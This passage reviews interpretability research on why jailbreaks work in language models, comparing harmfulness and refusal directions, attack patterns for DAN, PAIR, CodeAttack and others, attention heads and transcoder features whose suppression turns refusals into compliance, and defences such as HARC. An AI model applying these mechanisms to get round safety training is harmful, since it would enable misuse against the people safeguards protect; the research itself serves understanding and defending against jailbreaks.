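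At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered. Harmful instructions that the model mistakenly answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last post-instruction token. Harmless instructions that it mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations thus cluster by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last post-instruction token.

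Another possible explanation is that both positions encode harmfulness, and the later one is wrong whenever the model makes a mistake. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the post-instruction token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless instruction made the model refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions.

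The reply inversion task separates the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by making "No" the answer for a harmless request. The prompt follows each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. More harmfulness should push the reply towards "Certainly", while a tendency to produce refusing words should push it towards "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

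The bomb example is more informative than the cake example because the reply about the cake was already "No", and a direction that promotes words like "No" would keep it that way even if the model's assessment of harm had changed. With the bomb, adding the refusal direction had the opposite effect to adding the harmfulness direction, so the two directions do different things. But the task cannot show that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm untouched. Replying to a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors suggested that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

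Zhao and colleagues then measured which clusters prompts fell into when jailbroken with adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but for some jailbreaks the harmfulness signal stayed high. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness clusters identified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. These results support the idea that jailbreaks suppress refusal, but for at least some attacks they count against Yu and colleagues' further suggestion that jailbreaks do so by making a harmful request look benign.

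### Three attacks with different patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three attacks. DAN ("Do Anything Now") uses handwritten templates that give the model an unrestricted persona. CodeAttack disguises the request as a code-completion task, and PAIR rewrites the request. The table covers successful jailbreaks of Llama at layer 27 of 32, with plain prompts for comparison.

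| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | active | active |
| DAN | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | negative | active |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |
| Harmless | inactive | inactive |

The PAIR result is hard to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. It also contradicts the claim in the paper's list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. The choice of layer may matter, because layer 27 is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded when choosing a refusal direction. However, Chua and colleagues report that the patterns hold across a range of layers.

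The results for Qwen are less clear. In one part of their analysis, Chua and colleagues describe DAN and PAIR as moderate to high along both directions, but elsewhere they report that PAIR makes the harmfulness component negative in both models. The evidence for a contrast between DAN and PAIR therefore comes mainly from Llama. CodeAttack prompts look much like harmless ones in both models.

Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer and measured harmfulness and refusal signals along directions computed from answers. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were as strong as in other harmful answers, and under CodeAttack they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless answers. A signal that is missing when the answer begins can therefore return as the model writes. Yu and colleagues measured activations only on the prompt, so their adversarial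 shifts would not capture this return.

HARC is a defence that trains a model so that both directions are active on harmful requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, it reduced PAIR's score on Llama from 0.47 to 0.06, but CodeAttack's only from 0.35 to 0.29. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced PAIR's score to 0.047, so HARC's improvement against PAIR is weak evidence about how PAIR works.

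### Which token Yu and colleagues measured

Yu and colleagues describe the token position they use as the last token of the user's turn. This could mean the last token of the instruction or a template token that follows it, and either reading conflicts with part of the HARC study.

- If they used the last instruction token, their refusal feature is closer to a harmfulness direction. They found that handwritten templates weaken it, but DAN, a handwritten template, leaves harmfulness active.
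- If they used a post-instruction token, their feature is closer to a refusal direction. They found that PAIR weakens it, but in the HARC study PAIR leaves refusal active.

Their interventions don't settle the matter. Adding either direction can cause refusal, so restoration could block jailbreaks whichever signal the feature represents.

The results may still be compatible, because a signal can fall and remain positive. In the earlier example, harmless prompts average 1 along the refusal direction. A jailbreak that moves a prompt from (6, 2) to (4, 3.5) still produces a shift with a cosine of 0.8, but the prompt remains 3 units above the harmless average, so a plot of its final position would show an active refusal direction.

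This would reconcile the measurements but weaken the claim. RFA lowers the component to 1, so a jailbreak that stops at 4 lowers it only partway. If the model still complies, either a partial drop is enough or the jailbreak also works in some other way. Chua and colleagues used a newer Llama model and different harmless prompts, which might also explain the conflict.

### Attention heads that attacks weaken

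In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (ICML 2026), Yin, Han and Li provide some evidence of a partial drop. They used three attacks from Yu and colleagues' study (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) and many-shot jailbreaking. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

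Yin's team took a refusal direction from a middle layer and used the model's weights to work out which output from each earlier attention head would strengthen it. They then scored each head's contribution to refusal on a given prompt. In Llama-3, the scores of 118 of the 416 heads differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Under attack, 21 of these heads contributed less to refusal, 17 contributed more, and 80 changed little. Llama-2 had 82 such heads, of which 20 contributed less, 19 more, and 43 changed little. In both models, the weakened heads were concentrated in the first four layers and the strengthened ones in layers 5 to 12.

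Yin and colleagues tested whether the weakened heads matter by reducing their contribution to refusal on harmful requests that the models normally refused. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing about 20 randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Yin and colleagues caution that although suppressing these heads is enough to jailbreak a model, real attacks may also work in other ways. Their main analysis pooled the attacks, so it does not show that each attack weakens the same heads.

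Refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell under attack. The heads' mean absolute activation dropped by 44% in Llama-2, from 0.397 on plain harmful prompts to 0.222, and by 28% in Llama-3, from 0.0086 to 0.0062. This fits the idea that a jailbreak can lower a signal without removing it.

However, absolute values leave out the sign. If one head adds 1 to the refusal signal and another subtracts 1, their mean absolute activation is 1, but their contributions cancel out in the residual stream. The plots for these layers show heads of both signs, so the total refusal signal may have fallen further than the averages did.

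It is also unclear what keeps the strengthened heads active. Yin and colleagues separated the original request's contribution from that of the text the attack added. The request contributed similar amounts to the weakened and strengthened heads, while the added text lowered the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened ones by about as much. They conclude that the model keeps a representation of harmful content. But since the strengthening comes from the added text, these heads might instead respond to wording typical of jailbreaks.

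Their detector, which reads a wider set of activations, gives better evidence that information about harm survives. On SALAD-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts, the detector scored 0.976 out of 1 with Gemma-2B, while the model's own refusals, used as a detector, scored 0.270. The gap was much smaller with Llama-2-7B, at 0.649 against 0.581.

### One direction or several

Yin and colleagues measured refusal along one direction, as Yu and colleagues did at each layer, but refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 11 different directions that have similar effects when used for steering.

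These findings are stronger evidence against a single refusal feature than against a shared mechanism. If refusal depended on five directions and every jailbreak suppressed all five, the attacks would still share a mechanism, and a defender could protect all five directions. Steering along different refusal directions has similar effects, which also suggests that the directions feed into the same later computation. Attacks on different directions could then have the same result.

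Having several refusal directions makes a shared mechanism harder to demonstrate. If an attack moved a prompt exactly opposite to the direction for one refusal category, its shift would typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 with the reverse of another category's direction. Yu and colleagues' cosines for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were no higher than that. Two attacks could therefore align with the refusal feature as closely as those in their study did while acting mainly on different directions.

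### Safety features that PAIR suppresses

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied much narrower features than the refusal feature. They used transcoders, which are networks that break down the computation of a multi-layer perceptron into many learned features. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt, either because they are irrelevant to it or because active features suppress them when they would otherwise respond. Swain and Dutta looked for suppressed safety features in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

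Swain and Dutta found that switching off a single safety feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance. When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, the highest-ranked features were suppressed two to four times as strongly, and their activation fell by up to 80%. When Swain and Dutta strengthened the suppressing features without changing the prompt, the models complied with more of the related harmful requests. Strengthening random features did not have this effect.

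This supports Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR weakens refusal, and it is hard to reconcile with the HARC study's finding that the refusal direction was active. However, the 80% is the largest fall, and a typical one may be much smaller. In Swain and Dutta's example, a request is reframed as fiction, and features related to stories suppress a safety feature. Adversarial suffixes seem to work differently, by drawing attention away from the request. If so, the attacks may all weaken refusal, but in different ways.

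### Which prompts break a model

Yu and colleagues did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same data with different random seeds and found that models from separate pretraining runs were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts. They then examined whether the refusal direction could help explain the differences.

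This part of the study began with 12 models, from three pretraining runs with four rounds of safety training each. Chang's team collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. In all 12 models, prompts with a lower component along the refusal direction got past refusal more often, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Squared, these correlations mean that the component accounts for roughly 30% to 61% of the variation between prompts.

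Part of this correlation could come from the requests, since a mildly harmful request may have a low refusal component and get an answer even without the jailbreak. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared how two models from different pretraining runs responded to the same prompt. If the refusal component matters, the model with the higher component should refuse more often. Across 72 new pairs of models, the difference in refusal component, measured at layer 13 and the last token before the answer, had a correlation of 0.575 with the difference in refusal. Chang and colleagues had chosen this layer and token using the original 12 models, before collecting the new data.

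The result depended heavily on position. The correlation was only 0.306 at layer 11 and the second-to-last token, and at most 0.23 at earlier post-instruction tokens in the 1-billion-parameter models. Researchers who measure the refusal direction at the wrong token could easily miss much of its connection with jailbreak success.

Chang and colleagues also changed the refusal component directly in one model. Lowering it by two standard deviations, calculated across prompts, raised the share of responses without a refusal from 48.4% to 74.1%, and raising it by the same amount reduced that share to 21.4%. The judge model missed many refusals, so the true shares are probably lower. The jailbreaks were templates and other fluent prompts, so these results do not cover gibberish suffixes like those from GCG.

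In a control experiment in the same study, Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the component along this direction depended almost entirely on which token ended the instruction. In their data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction apparently reflected a difference in punctuation. This cannot fully explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because their harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about harm. But Yu and colleagues used the same datasets as Chang and colleagues, AdvBench and Alpaca. If Yu and colleagues measured the last instruction token, their refusal feature may partly reflect how the instructions ended, and a jailbreak could shift a prompt along it just by changing the final token.
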